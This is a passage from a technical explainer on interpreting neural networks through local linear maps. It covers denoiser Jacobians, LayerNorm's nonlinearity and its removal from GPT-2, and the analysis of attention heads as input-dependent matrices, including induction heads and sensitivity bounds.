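where Cov[x | y] is the covariance of the clean image x given y. It describes how uncertain we still are about x in each direction after seeing y. This matrix is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors, and for a bias-free denoiser the output is the sum of the input's components along them, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. For a single number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance 9, with noise of variance 1, the factor is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Directions in which images vary a lot survive, and directions in which they hardly vary shrink to almost nothing.

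For a denoiser, the local matrix has a meaning that doesn't depend on how the network computes it, and it can be compared with a correct answer. The average squared error of the best denoiser is σ² times the average sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, so good denoising requires most of them to be small.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained bias-free ReLU networks on pictures of faces. Networks trained on 100 or fewer images memorised them. But two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces learned almost the same function, and generated nearly identical new faces from the same noise. The patterns in their matrices therefore don't depend on one particular training set. The eigenvectors were ripples that followed the outlines of the face and filled its smooth areas, with finer ripples at smaller eigenvalues. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call such a set of eigenvectors a geometry-adaptive harmonic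 basis.

Ripples might work best for faces in particular, so the researchers also tested the networks on artificial images with known solutions. The first kind had smooth areas separated by smooth outlines. Ripples of this sort are close to optimal for these images. As the noise level σ falls, the squared error can at best shrink as σ^(2α/(α+1)), where α measures the smoothness. The networks matched this rate.

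Ripples are a poor choice for the second kind, pictures of a disk that varied in only five ways: two for position, and one each for size, brightness and background brightness. When the noise is weak, the best matrix has five sizeable eigenvalues, one for each kind of change. The network's first five eigenvectors closely matched the directions of these changes, but the network also kept extra ripples along the disk's edge and in the background. These let noise through, so the error fell more slowly than it should have. Networks trained on faces whose pixels were all shuffled in the same way also did much worse than networks trained on normal faces.

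This is good evidence that the eigenvectors reveal how the networks work, because the preference for ripples correctly predicted where the networks would fail. The preference seems to come partly from convolution, whose eigenvectors are waves when the kernel wraps around at the image edges. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of this preference in convolutional diffusion models, but not in a transformer-based one.

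### Genes and traits

The biological models from Arcadia Science use the same construction. They have no biases and use ReLU or leaky ReLU, so the Jacobian times the input reproduces the output up to rounding error.

UMAP places cells on a map so that cells with similar gene activity are close together. In one study, a neural network learned to compute each cell's position from its gene activity. Averaging the genes' exact contributions over all cells of one type shows which genes determine that type's position. Biologists usually look instead for genes whose activity differs between clusters on the finished map, which can turn up genes that the network didn't use to place the cells. The exact contributions are hard to check biologically, though, because we don't know the right answer for real cells.

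For this reason, simulated data are a useful test. In *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network*, Bell, Cheveralls and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict a trait from simulated genes whose effects were known. Some effects were additive, so a gene variant changed the trait by the same amount whatever other variants were present. Others were epistatic, so the effect of one variant depended on another.

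Suppose the trait is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + e·x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ record the variants at two places in the genome and e is the strength of their interaction. The derivative with respect to x₁ is a₁ + e·x₂. If we code the variants so that x₂ averages zero, the average derivative is a₁, the additive effect. Raising x₂ by 1 raises the derivative by e. A single local matrix gives only the sum a₁ + e·x₂, so separating the two terms requires comparing matrices across inputs with different values of x₂.

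Bell and colleagues accurately recovered the additive effects by averaging the Jacobian over the test data. To find interactions, they averaged it for every combination of variants at pairs of locations, which closely recovered the interaction strengths. The method worked for various genetic patterns and with substantial random variation in the trait, though they say it works "under certain conditions".

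Euler's theorem explains why this success was not guaranteed. If a₁, a₂ and e all equal 1, the trait at (1, 1) is 3 and its true derivatives are 2 and 2, which add up to 4. A bias-free network that predicts the trait correctly must have a local matrix whose two entries add up to 3, so they can't both equal the true derivatives. The sums differ because the interaction has degree 2 and the network has degree 1. Since a network can reconstruct the output exactly and still give wrong gene effects, the comparison with known effects did test the averaging procedure. The test covered simulated traits, and real traits may depend on more complicated interactions.

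### Why classifiers' matrices look noisy

For an image classifier, the row of the local matrix for one class has one weight per pixel, so it can be viewed as an image. This image usually looks like static rather than the class. Satkiewicz (2025) argues in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* that much of this static comes from units that are barely active.

The toy network shows the problem at (1.51, 1.5), close to the boundary where the local matrix jumps from (3, −1) to (1, 1). There, the first unit adds only 0.02 to an output of 2.03 but adds its full weights, (2, −2), to the matrix.

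Ordinary training mostly adjusts outputs, which don't jump at the boundary between linear regions, so it does little to keep the matrix's jumps there small. A deep classifier has many units near zero for any image, and the jumps they cause in the matrix add up.

Denoisers are different because their training discourages this kind of sensitivity. Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out that a denoiser's expected error can be written as a sum that includes 2σ² times the trace of the Jacobian (the sum of its diagonal entries). Training on noisy images therefore shrinks the matrix in directions that don't help reconstruct the photograph. Satkiewicz suggests that adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images altered to fool it, may have a similar effect.

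His remedy for existing classifiers needs no retraining. The network processes the image as usual, but the backward pass, which computes the gradient, replaces each ReLU's factor of 0 or 1 with sigmoid(z/0.3), where z is the unit's value before the ReLU. The factor is near 1 for strongly active units, near 0 for strongly inactive ones, and about 0.5 for units with z near 0. Satkiewicz calls the result an excitation pullback. In the toy network, it changes little across the wall, from about (2.02, −0.02) at (1.51, 1.5) to about (1.98, 0.02) at (1.5, 1.51).

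The constant 0.3 sets how soft the gates are, and so where the method falls between the exact matrix for one region and a single matrix that ignores the activations. As the constant approaches zero, the gates become ordinary masks and the method gives the true gradient, while increasing it moves every factor toward one half and the result toward a scaled-down layer product.

Satkiewicz applied it to three classifiers trained on ImageNet (ResNet50, VGG11 with batch normalisation, and DenseNet121) and also softened max-pooling in the backward pass. The ordinary gradients looked like static, while the softened ones showed recognisable features that were similar across the three networks. Changing an image in the direction of the softened gradient for another class quickly added visible features of that class. Values between about 0.15 and 0.5 also worked in place of 0.3.

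Once softened, the matrix no longer reproduces the network's output. At (0, 0.5), both of the toy network's units are off and the output is 0, but the softened matrix and bias give −0.24. The softened matrix also isn't the network's gradient, so it doesn't correctly predict the effect of a very small change to the input. Satkiewicz acknowledges that classifying images with the softened matrices could give different answers from the network.

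He suggests they might still be faithful because a stable set of active paths emerges early in training and largely determines the network's decisions. In his theory, the ordinary masks are a noisy version of that set. If so, the softened gradient would be closer than the true gradient to the gradient of the simpler underlying function. But the main evidence is that the pictures look sensible, and suppressing weakly active units could make them look cleaner even if the theory is wrong.

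## Why normalisation breaks the linear picture

In a ReLU network without biases, the Jacobian times the input equals the output. Adding a single normalisation layer at the end makes that product zero. Transformers normalise the input to each attention layer and each feed-forward layer, and normalise again before the final output, so any description of a transformer with matrices has to account for normalisation.

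### One nonlinear step

LayerNorm takes a vector x of H numbers and returns

γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. As in batch normalisation, γ and β are a trained gain and shift, and σ includes a small stabilising constant.

Subtracting the mean is linear because it multiplies x by the matrix I − (1/H)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. This projection removes the part of x along (1, 1, …, 1). The gain multiplies by a diagonal matrix, and the shift makes the result affine. Only the division by σ is nonlinear. RMSNorm, the other common choice, doesn't subtract the mean and has no shift. It divides x by the root mean square of its entries, √((x₁² + … + x_H²)/H), then applies a gain.

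Park, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* that LayerNorm always computes its statistics from the current input, whereas batch normalisation uses stored averages after training.

Dividing by σ discards the vector's length and keeps its direction. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a projection onto a sphere, because every centred vector ends up √H from the origin. If the vector has two entries, centring leaves a single dimension, so the "sphere" is two points. LayerNorm turns both (3, 4) and (3, 400) into (−1, 1), because its output depends only on which number is larger.

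### The Jacobian sends the input to zero

Doubling x also doubles σ, so the normalised vector stays the same. The same holds for any positive scaling, so the division is homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem its Jacobian satisfies J(x)x = 0.

Take RMSNorm at (3, 4), with a gain of 1 and no stabilising constant. The root mean square is √12.5 ≈ 3.54, so the output is about (0.85, 1.13). If r is the root mean square, the Jacobian is

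J(x) = (1/r)·(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²),

which at (3, 4) has the rows (0.181, −0.136) and (−0.136, 0.102). Multiplying it by (3, 4) gives (0, 0), apart from rounding. The stabilising constant ε makes almost no difference. According to a formula in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* by Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), it changes the product from zero to the output times ε/r². With ε = 10⁻⁵, that is less than a millionth of the output.

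The Jacobian correctly describes small changes, since lengthening the input vector doesn't change the output. But it can't be used to divide the output among the inputs, because the resulting shares add up to zero.

Freezing the denominator solves this problem. If we treat 1/r as the constant 0.283, RMSNorm becomes multiplication by 0.283, which turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13) as required. But the frozen map mispredicts how the output changes with the input. If the first entry rises from 3 to 4, RMSNorm returns (1, 1), while the frozen map returns (1.13, 1.13). The squares of RMSNorm's outputs always add up to H, here 2, so enlarging one input entry shrinks the other outputs, which the frozen map leaves unchanged.

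### Folding the linear parts and freezing the rest

When a layer with weights W and bias b reads a normalised vector, it computes

W·LN(x) + b = (1/σ)·[W·diag(γ)·(I − (1/H)11ᵀ)]x + (Wβ + b).

The matrix in square brackets depends only on the weights, so we can compute it once and use it in place of W. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies this to every matrix that reads from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. It also removes the mean from everything that layers add to the stream, since LayerNorm subtracts the mean before any later layer reads it. Once the linear parts are folded into the weights, LayerNorm and RMSNorm both just divide by one number.

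That number, σ, is different for each token. It multiplies all the connections into a layer by the same factor, so it doesn't change which of them is strongest. But the strength of a path through several layers is multiplied by a new factor at each one. If each of four factors could be 10% above or below its typical value, the path's strength could be anywhere from 34% below to 46% above what the typical values give.

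Researchers usually freeze σ, either at its value for the input they want to explain or at an average over many texts. Park and colleagues use the input's own value, which gives a matrix that is exact for that input. Using an average gives one matrix for all inputs, but it changes the model's output on nearly all of them.

Freezing also simplifies the study of small changes. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, look for the directions inside a model that most promote each word. They fold the gain and mean subtraction of the final normalisation into the model's output matrix and hold σ fixed. Freezing σ is fairly safe here because all the candidate words at one position share the same value. Unless the normalisation also adds a shift, σ can't change the words' ranking, though it does change the probability the model assigns to the top word.

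The essential problem with the true Jacobian is that its product with the input vanishes. At (3, 4), this happens even though the Jacobian's entries are similar in size to the factor obtained by freezing σ. Park and colleagues instead say that prior work froze σ because the entries are near zero.

### How good the frozen version is

With a frozen matrix, we can divide the normalised vector into shares that add up exactly, but a component's share can differ from the effect of removing it. Park and colleagues use such shares to separate what the camera, radar and other sensors contribute to a self-driving car's perception network. If the camera supplies (3, 0) and the radar supplies (0, 4), their shares with the denominator frozen are (0.85, 0) and (0, 1.13). But if we switched off the radar, RMSNorm would turn (3, 0) into (1.41, 0), which is larger than the camera's share.

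*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this discrepancy in GPT-2 small. The last matrix of a language model turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token. With σ frozen, a method called direct logit attribution gives each attention head (one of several parallel attention computations in a layer) an exact share of each logit. Baroni and colleagues compared each head's share of the correct token's logit with the true change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed σ. On 1,000 passages, the average gap was 49% of the average true change.

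A small change in σ can cause a large error of this kind. Suppose a head contributes 1 to a logit of 20, and removing the head reduces σ by 2.5%. The other contributions, which total 19, then grow to about 19.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5. The frozen estimate is 1, twice the true effect. Some of the measured error may be harmless, because the comparison covered only the correct token's logit, and adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the probabilities.

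Su and colleagues tested freezing under a much larger disturbance. They studied massive activations, a few entries in a model's internal vectors that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Setting a massive activation to zero also enlarges all the other entries after normalisation. For example, the vector (100, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of about 50, so RMSNorm shrinks each 1 to 0.02. If we set the 100 to zero, each 1 becomes 1.15, about 58 times as large.

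To separate these effects, Su and colleagues deleted the four largest entries in the first token's vector wherever it entered a full attention layer. In one version, RMSNorm recomputed its denominator as usual. In the other, it kept the denominator from before the deletion, so the remaining entries did not grow. They tested two models that mix ordinary and linear attention, with nominal sizes of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives the models' average accuracy on four tasks that require retrieving facts from a text.

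| Model | No deletion | Deletion, ordinary denominator | Deletion, frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3B | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Freezing the denominator reduced the damage on all four tasks in the smaller model but increased it on three of the four in the larger one. So we can't assume that rescaling always makes a deletion look worse than it is, or always better. With only two models, we can't tell whether size explains the difference. Deleting four random entries instead of the large ones had almost no effect on average accuracy, so the large entries themselves matter.

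### What normalisation can compute

Normalisation can do more than rescale a computation. Ni and colleagues studied networks whose only nonlinearity is LayerNorm. A standard test has four points, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the other. No affine function can separate the classes, because both pairs have the same midpoint and therefore the same average score.

Dividing a vector by its length makes the problem easy. In a simplified version of Ni and colleagues' solution, an affine layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − x₂, 1), and the next step divides this vector by its length. The second entry is then 1 for the first class, where x₁ = x₂, and about 0.71 for the other. LayerNorm on three numbers can perform this division, because centring them leaves two dimensions.

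Ni and colleagues prove that the same approach works for any m different points with any labels. Some network with three units per layer classifies them all correctly, using a number of LayerNorms proportional to m. For two classes, the construction first places all the points on a line. It takes the leftmost point and the next point of the same class, moves the origin midway between them, and lifts the line by half the distance between them. Dividing each point by its length then puts every point on a circle, with the chosen pair at mirror-image positions and equal heights. Keeping only the height merges them. Any other pair that merges must lie between these two, where all the points belong to the other class, so the classes never mix. Repeating this step at most m − 2 times leaves one point per class. With more than two classes, an extra step is needed to prevent mixing.

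This proves that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, so Ni and colleagues also trained such networks to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images. The networks with LayerNorm reached a training accuracy of 55.9%, compared with 18.5% for a linear classifier. On randomly labelled MNIST digits, the difference was much smaller, with 19.4% for the networks and 15.4% for the linear classifier. With batch normalisation instead, the networks did not beat the linear classifier on either dataset.

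They also removed the ReLUs from a residual network and trained it on the true CIFAR-10 labels. Its test accuracy was 39.3% with batch normalisation and 62.9% with LayerNorm. Normalising groups of eight channels separately at each image position raised it to 86.7%. A network can therefore do well on a real task with normalisation as its only nonlinearity, so it is risky to treat the normalisation denominator as a minor detail.

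### Removing normalisation from a trained model

Language models have other nonlinearities, so they may work without this one. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tested this on GPT-2 small, which has 25 normalisation layers. Replacing σ with its average in every layer at once broke the model, and fine-tuning could not repair it, even though σ varies little between texts except at the first token and at end-of-text markers, where it is much larger. The model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, became undefined or stayed far above 20. Guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

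Heimersheim successfully removed the LayerNorms by replacing σ with a constant in one layer at a time and fine-tuning the model between removals. The first token and the end-of-text markers had their own constant until near the end. The normalisation that feeds the attention values was more sensitive than the one that feeds the queries and keys, so Heimersheim removed it later. The process took about two hours on one GPU. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the final model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned the same way with its LayerNorms kept. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is like training a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million.

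Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They penalised variation in σ between tokens to keep the larger models stable. The table shows the losses on a version of the Pile that excludes passages containing tokens missing from OpenWebText.

| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
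| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Fine-tuning on OpenWebText made the models slightly worse on this data even when they kept LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm added only about 0.01 to 0.06 compared with those models, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

The filtered results omit one serious failure. On the full Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. A few passages caused nearly all of the increase, apparently because the model was extremely confident in wrong answers. LayerNorm limits the size of the vector that determines the logits, and without it an unusual passage can produce very large logits.

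Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) reached similar results with other models in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. They gradually replaced normalisation with fixed linear or affine maps, either during training from scratch or during fine-tuning. Removing the normalisations inside the model increased the loss only slightly and made text generation up to 1.18 times faster. The final normalisation, however, has a distinct role in fixing the scale of the vector that determines the logits.

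*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces all 25 normalisations in a model about the size of GPT-2 small with affine maps, so that a program can check explanations of the model with exact arithmetic. The loss rose by 0.009 in a single run, though 5,000 steps of extra fine-tuning may have hidden part of the effect of removing the normalisations. Folding the affine maps into the next layers at first seemed to change the model's outputs. The cause was 16-bit rounding, which affected the two algebraically identical versions differently.

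Another option is to train with a different operation from the start. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each normalisation with tanh(αx), applied to every entry separately. As Baroni and colleagues note, this shows that language models can work without LayerNorm, but tanh is also nonlinear. Changing one entry no longer affects the others, but freezing tanh requires a separate factor for every entry, while freezing LayerNorm requires only one for the whole vector.

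Researchers can leave normalisation out of small experimental models. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) did this in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* to study how a model learns to tell left from right. They also removed the feed-forward layers, and the simplified model still generalised similarly.

### What removal reveals about the original

Heimersheim argues that freezing LayerNorm probably doesn't hide important behaviour, since GPT-2 adapts so easily to having LayerNorm removed. But the original model may still use LayerNorm, even if it can learn to do without it.

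GPT-2 uses changes in the normalisation scale σ, at least to control its confidence. Its final feed-forward layer contains a few "confidence neurons", which have large weights but affect all the logits about equally. Their direct effect on the probabilities is therefore small, but a large output from one of them can increase σ and shrink the differences between logits. If two tokens' logits differ by 2, the probability split between them is 88% to 12%. Doubling σ halves the difference and changes the split to 73% to 27%. A linear description that holds σ fixed omits this mechanism.

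Baroni and colleagues tested three of these confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium by fixing each one at its average value. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm, which was also noticeably overconfident. They suspect that losing the confidence neurons only partly explains this overconfidence.

The models also differ in how they represent the first token. In GPT-2 medium, the length of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in the early layers, but without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. Removing LayerNorm also lowers the share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention, from 55% to 45%. An exact linear account of the modified model therefore may not describe the original, even if the two models predict text almost equally well.

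Direct logit attribution is exact in the modified models because their final normalisation is affine, so its error falls from 49% to zero. Baroni and colleagues expected a similar improvement in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a vector in one prompt with the corresponding vector from another. Researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for this method's errors, because the gradient vanishes along the vector's own direction. But on 480 prompts about who gave something to whom, the estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm. The errors probably come from the model's other nonlinearities, such as attention and the activation functions.

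## Attention as a matrix that depends on its input

Normalisation multiplies each token's vector by one number that depends on the input. An attention head uses a matrix of such numbers, called attention weights, with one for every pair of positions in the text. Freezing this matrix makes the head exactly linear, which has helped researchers work out how some small transformers make their predictions. But it leaves out how the head computes the attention weights, which is sometimes the most important part of the computation.

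### One head as one matrix

Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n tokens, where each row is a vector of d numbers. An attention head computes

H(X) = A(X)·X·W_V·W_O.

The value matrix W_V maps each token's vector to a shorter one, often with 64 or 128 entries, and the output matrix W_O maps the result back to a vector of length d. A(X) is the attention pattern, the n×n matrix of softmax weights. Row i contains the weights that position i uses to average across positions. In most language models a position can use only itself and earlier positions, so the entries above the diagonal are zero.

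W_V and W_O act on each token separately, while A only mixes tokens. To write the frozen head as one matrix, we stack the tokens' vectors into a single column of nd numbers. With M = W_V W_O, the head multiplies this column by the Kronecker product A ⊗ Mᵀ, an n×n grid of blocks where the block in row i and column j is A_ij·Mᵀ. M is transposed because the stacked vectors are columns instead of rows. If the first of two tokens attends only to itself, and the second attends to the first with weight 0.25 and to itself with weight 0.75, the top two blocks are Mᵀ and 0, and the bottom two are 0.25Mᵀ and 0.75Mᵀ.

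For 1,000 tokens with 768 numbers each, the full matrix has about 590 billion entries, but A and M together have fewer than 1.6 million. Every block of the full matrix is a multiple of the same matrix, so a head applies the same transformation to every token it attends to, and only the scale varies.

The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a layer with frozen attention patterns is a sum of Kronecker products. A convolution along the sequence is a special case. Each entry in its kernel acts like a head that always attends to one relative position, such as the previous token.

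### What a head moves and where from

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases a method of interpreting transformers on this form, separating two products of weights. The value–output product, W_V W_O, determines what a head outputs when it attends to a token. The query–key product, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines where the head attends, because the score that position i gives position j is x_i·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·x_jᵀ, divided by a constant, where x_i is row i of X. These products are more informative than the four separate matrices because many different pairs of matrices have the same product, as with any two linear layers.

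Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers that had attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and they ignored biases and normalisation. With one attention layer, the logits are

T·W_E·W_U + Σ_h A_h·T·W_E·M_h·W_U.

Here each row of T has a single 1 marking the token at that position, W_E turns tokens into vectors, and W_U turns vectors into logits. The first term predicts the next token from the current one alone, for example "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms contains the matrix W_E M_h W_U, whose entries show how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that matrix has 2.5 billion entries.

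These entries connect things with a known meaning, as the expanded weights of image classifiers do. Elhage and colleagues examined the largest entries and found that most heads mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's probability. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads copied, according to a measure based on eigenvalues.

The two products also predict mistakes. Suppose a head attends from "in" and from "at" back to an earlier "keep", and so raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". What the head writes depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights, which is good evidence that the two products describe how the head works. They compare the result to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but nobody can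 keep track of billions of entries.

### Paths through several heads

With their patterns frozen, two attention layers with residual connections expand into paths, just as two linear residual layers do. With one head per layer,

(I + A₂ ⊗ M₂ᵀ)(I + A₁ ⊗ M₁ᵀ) = I + A₁ ⊗ M₁ᵀ + A₂ ⊗ M₂ᵀ + A₂A₁ ⊗ (M₁M₂)ᵀ.

The last term has the form of a single head, with attention pattern A₂A₁ and value–output product M₁M₂. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head attends two tokens back.

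"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measured how much virtual heads matter by recording a model's attention patterns and running the model again with those patterns imposed. The first of these runs saved each head's output but added nothing to the residual stream, which left only the direct path from token to logits. Each later run added the outputs saved from the previous run, which allowed paths through one more head. In a two-layer model, the virtual heads hardly improved the predictions, and the important interaction between the layers was in the attention patterns.

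This interaction produces an induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". It depends on a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token, so that each position also carries information about the token before it. The scores of the second-layer head then include the term

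T·W·(A_prev·T)ᵀ,

where A_prev is the first head's pattern and W is the product of the weight matrices along this path. The current token enters directly on the query side, while the key side has moved by one position.

Suppose the text is a, b, c, a, with a marker at the start. Suppose also that A_prev always selects the previous token and that W is a large multiple of the identity, so that a token scores highly only against itself. The final a then gives position j a high score if the token before j is a. Only the position that holds b meets this condition, so the head attends to b, and its value–output product copies b into the prediction.

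Elhage and colleagues tested this account on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which words usually go together don't help. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. The eigenvalues of both products were also strongly positive, as matching and copying require. A later correction to one diagram showed more interaction between heads than first reported. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the account above is incomplete even for this model.

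If we freeze the induction head's attention pattern, the resulting matrix attributes the head's output to the earlier "Lovelace". It attributes none of the output to the match between the two occurrences of "Ada", although that match determined where the head attended.

### The two terms of the derivative

If the input changes by a small amount dX, the product rule gives the change in the head's output:

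dH = A·dX·M + dA·X·M.

The first term comes from changes in the tokens' values while the pattern stays fixed, and it is the only term a frozen head has. The second comes from changes in the pattern.

Suppose one position attends to two tokens with weights 0.25 and 0.75, and their values are 4 and 8. The output is 0.25·4 + 0.75·8 = 7. When the score of token k rises, its own weight p_k grows at the rate p_k(1 − p_k), and every other weight p_j falls at the rate p_j·p_k. If v_k is the value of token k and o is the output, the output therefore changes at the rate

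p_k·(v_k − o).

For the second token, the derivative is 0.75 × (8 − 7) = 0.75, while the frozen map gives 0. For the first token, it is 0.25 × (4 − 7) = −0.75. The two derivatives sum to zero because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the softmax. Linear estimates from these derivatives are accurate only for small changes. Raising the second score by 1 gives an output of 7.56, while the linear estimate is 7.75.

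Each score depends on both a query and a key, so the second term has two parts. Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, write out the full derivative. With vectors as columns, a small change in token m changes the head's output at position r through the matrix

A_rm·Mᵀ + [m = r]·Mᵀ·Σ_r·Bᵀ + A_rm·Mᵀ·(x_m − μ_r)·(Bᵀx_r)ᵀ.

B is the query–key product divided by the usual constant. μ_r is the attention-weighted average of the tokens' vectors, and Σ_r is their attention-weighted covariance. [m = r] is 1 if the two positions are the same and 0 otherwise. The first term is the frozen map, the second is the effect of changing the query, and the third is the effect of changing a key. In the third term, x_m − μ_r corresponds to v_k − o in the example.

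The formula also shows when freezing the attention pattern is harmless. If all the tokens a head attends to have the same vector, then Σ_r and x_m − μ_r are both zero, and any shift of attention between these tokens leaves the output unchanged.

When the vectors differ, the frozen map can even mispredict whether a small change to a token shrinks or grows as it passes through an attention layer. Do and Thai derived a test, based on the eigenvalues of a matrix, that finds changes that shrink when the attention pattern is frozen but grow when it can change with the input. At one point in layer 23 of GPT-2 medium, every change within a 47-dimensional space behaved this way. They then ran the model with small changes to its internal vectors, and the results matched the predictions for all the directions they tested there.

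Do and Thai also found such changes in small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They compared the models on only two prompts each, so it is unclear how often this matters in practice. They also searched random directions and found no examples within their limit on tries, so these changes may be uncommon in random directions.

### No regions and no global bound

In a ReLU network, the local matrix stays the same throughout a region, but softmax attention has no such regions. With two tokens, the output is v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)·sigmoid(s₂ − s₁), where v₁ and v₂ are the tokens' values and s₁ and s₂ are their scores. The sigmoid isn't linear on any interval, so unless the values are equal, the output changes nonlinearly with the difference between the scores. In exact arithmetic, softmax weights are also never zero, so every token the head is allowed to attend to keeps some weight, whereas a ReLU unit can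 output exactly zero.

Attention's output can also change arbitrarily fast as its input changes. A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant K, any change in the input changes the output by at most K times as much. For a linear map, the smallest such K is the largest singular value. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layers' largest singular values is a valid K for a whole ReLU network, however many regions it has. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no such K if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

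The proof uses a token whose vector is zero. Suppose three tokens are the numbers 0, c and −c, the score of a pair is the product of its two numbers, and each token's value is the token itself. The first token's scores are all zero, so it attends equally to all three tokens and its output is 0. The derivative of that output with respect to the first token is 1/3 + 2c²/3, where 2c²/3 is the variance of the three numbers. This derivative is 67 when c is 10 and 6,667 when c is 100, while the derivative of the frozen map is 1/3 in both cases.

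Kim and colleagues propose a version of attention that has a Lipschitz constant. It scores each query-key pair by the negative squared distance between them, and uses the same weights for queries and keys. Their bound on K grows roughly as √N·log N for N tokens. Standard attention also has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs are limited in size. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this limit is a minor restriction in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. Normalisation before an attention layer also limits the size of the vectors that the layer receives.

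A finite constant can still be too large to be useful. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound for standard attention grows with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) shows that the dependence on length comes from how we measure a change, and that it disappears if we look only at the token that changes most. The part of the bound due to the pattern still grows with the square of the input size, as in the example with c, while the part due to the values does not.

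### How sensitive the softmax is

Emadi also gives an exact formula for how much a softmax can respond to small changes in its scores. If each score moves by at most a small amount δ, then to first order the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most θδ, where

θ = 4 · max over S of p(S)(1 − p(S)).

Here S is any set of tokens, and p(S) is their total weight. The largest response comes from choosing the set S that maximizes p(S)(1 − p(S)), then raising every score in it by δ and lowering all the others by δ. For the weights 0.25 and 0.75, θ is 4·0.25·0.75 = 0.75. Raising the second score by δ and lowering the first by δ moves 0.375δ of weight from the first token to the second, so the absolute changes add up to 0.75δ.

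θ reaches its maximum of 1 whenever we can split the tokens into two groups that each have half the weight. This is possible for the weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so that pattern is as sensitive as a uniform one. Sensitivity is low only when one token dominates. If a single token has 90% of the weight, θ is 0.36, and at 99% it is 0.04.

To track changes during training, Emadi trained a GPT-2-style model with 774 million parameters three times from different random starting points. Finding the best set S exactly is too hard for long sequences, so Emadi chose S with a simple procedure, which can only underestimate θ. Over 2,000 updates, the largest weight in each row of the attention pattern rose from an average of 0.010 to 0.174, while the median estimate of θ stayed at 0.995 or higher in all three layers measured. But a minority of rows became much less sensitive. In the middle layer, the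 5th percentile of the estimates was between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the run, and a single token had close to 90% of the weight in rows below that level.

Attention can therefore become much more concentrated and still be sensitive to its input, so a concentrated pattern is a poor reason to assume that freezing the attention matrix is accurate. But these runs covered only the start of training, and fully trained models may have more rows where a single token dominates. Changes in the attention weights also affect the output only if the attended tokens have different value vectors.

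### Attention weights as a measure of influence

Researchers often want just one number for how much each input token influences each output position. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, gets this number by multiplying attention patterns. It averages the pattern over the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and computes

(A_N + I) … (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I).

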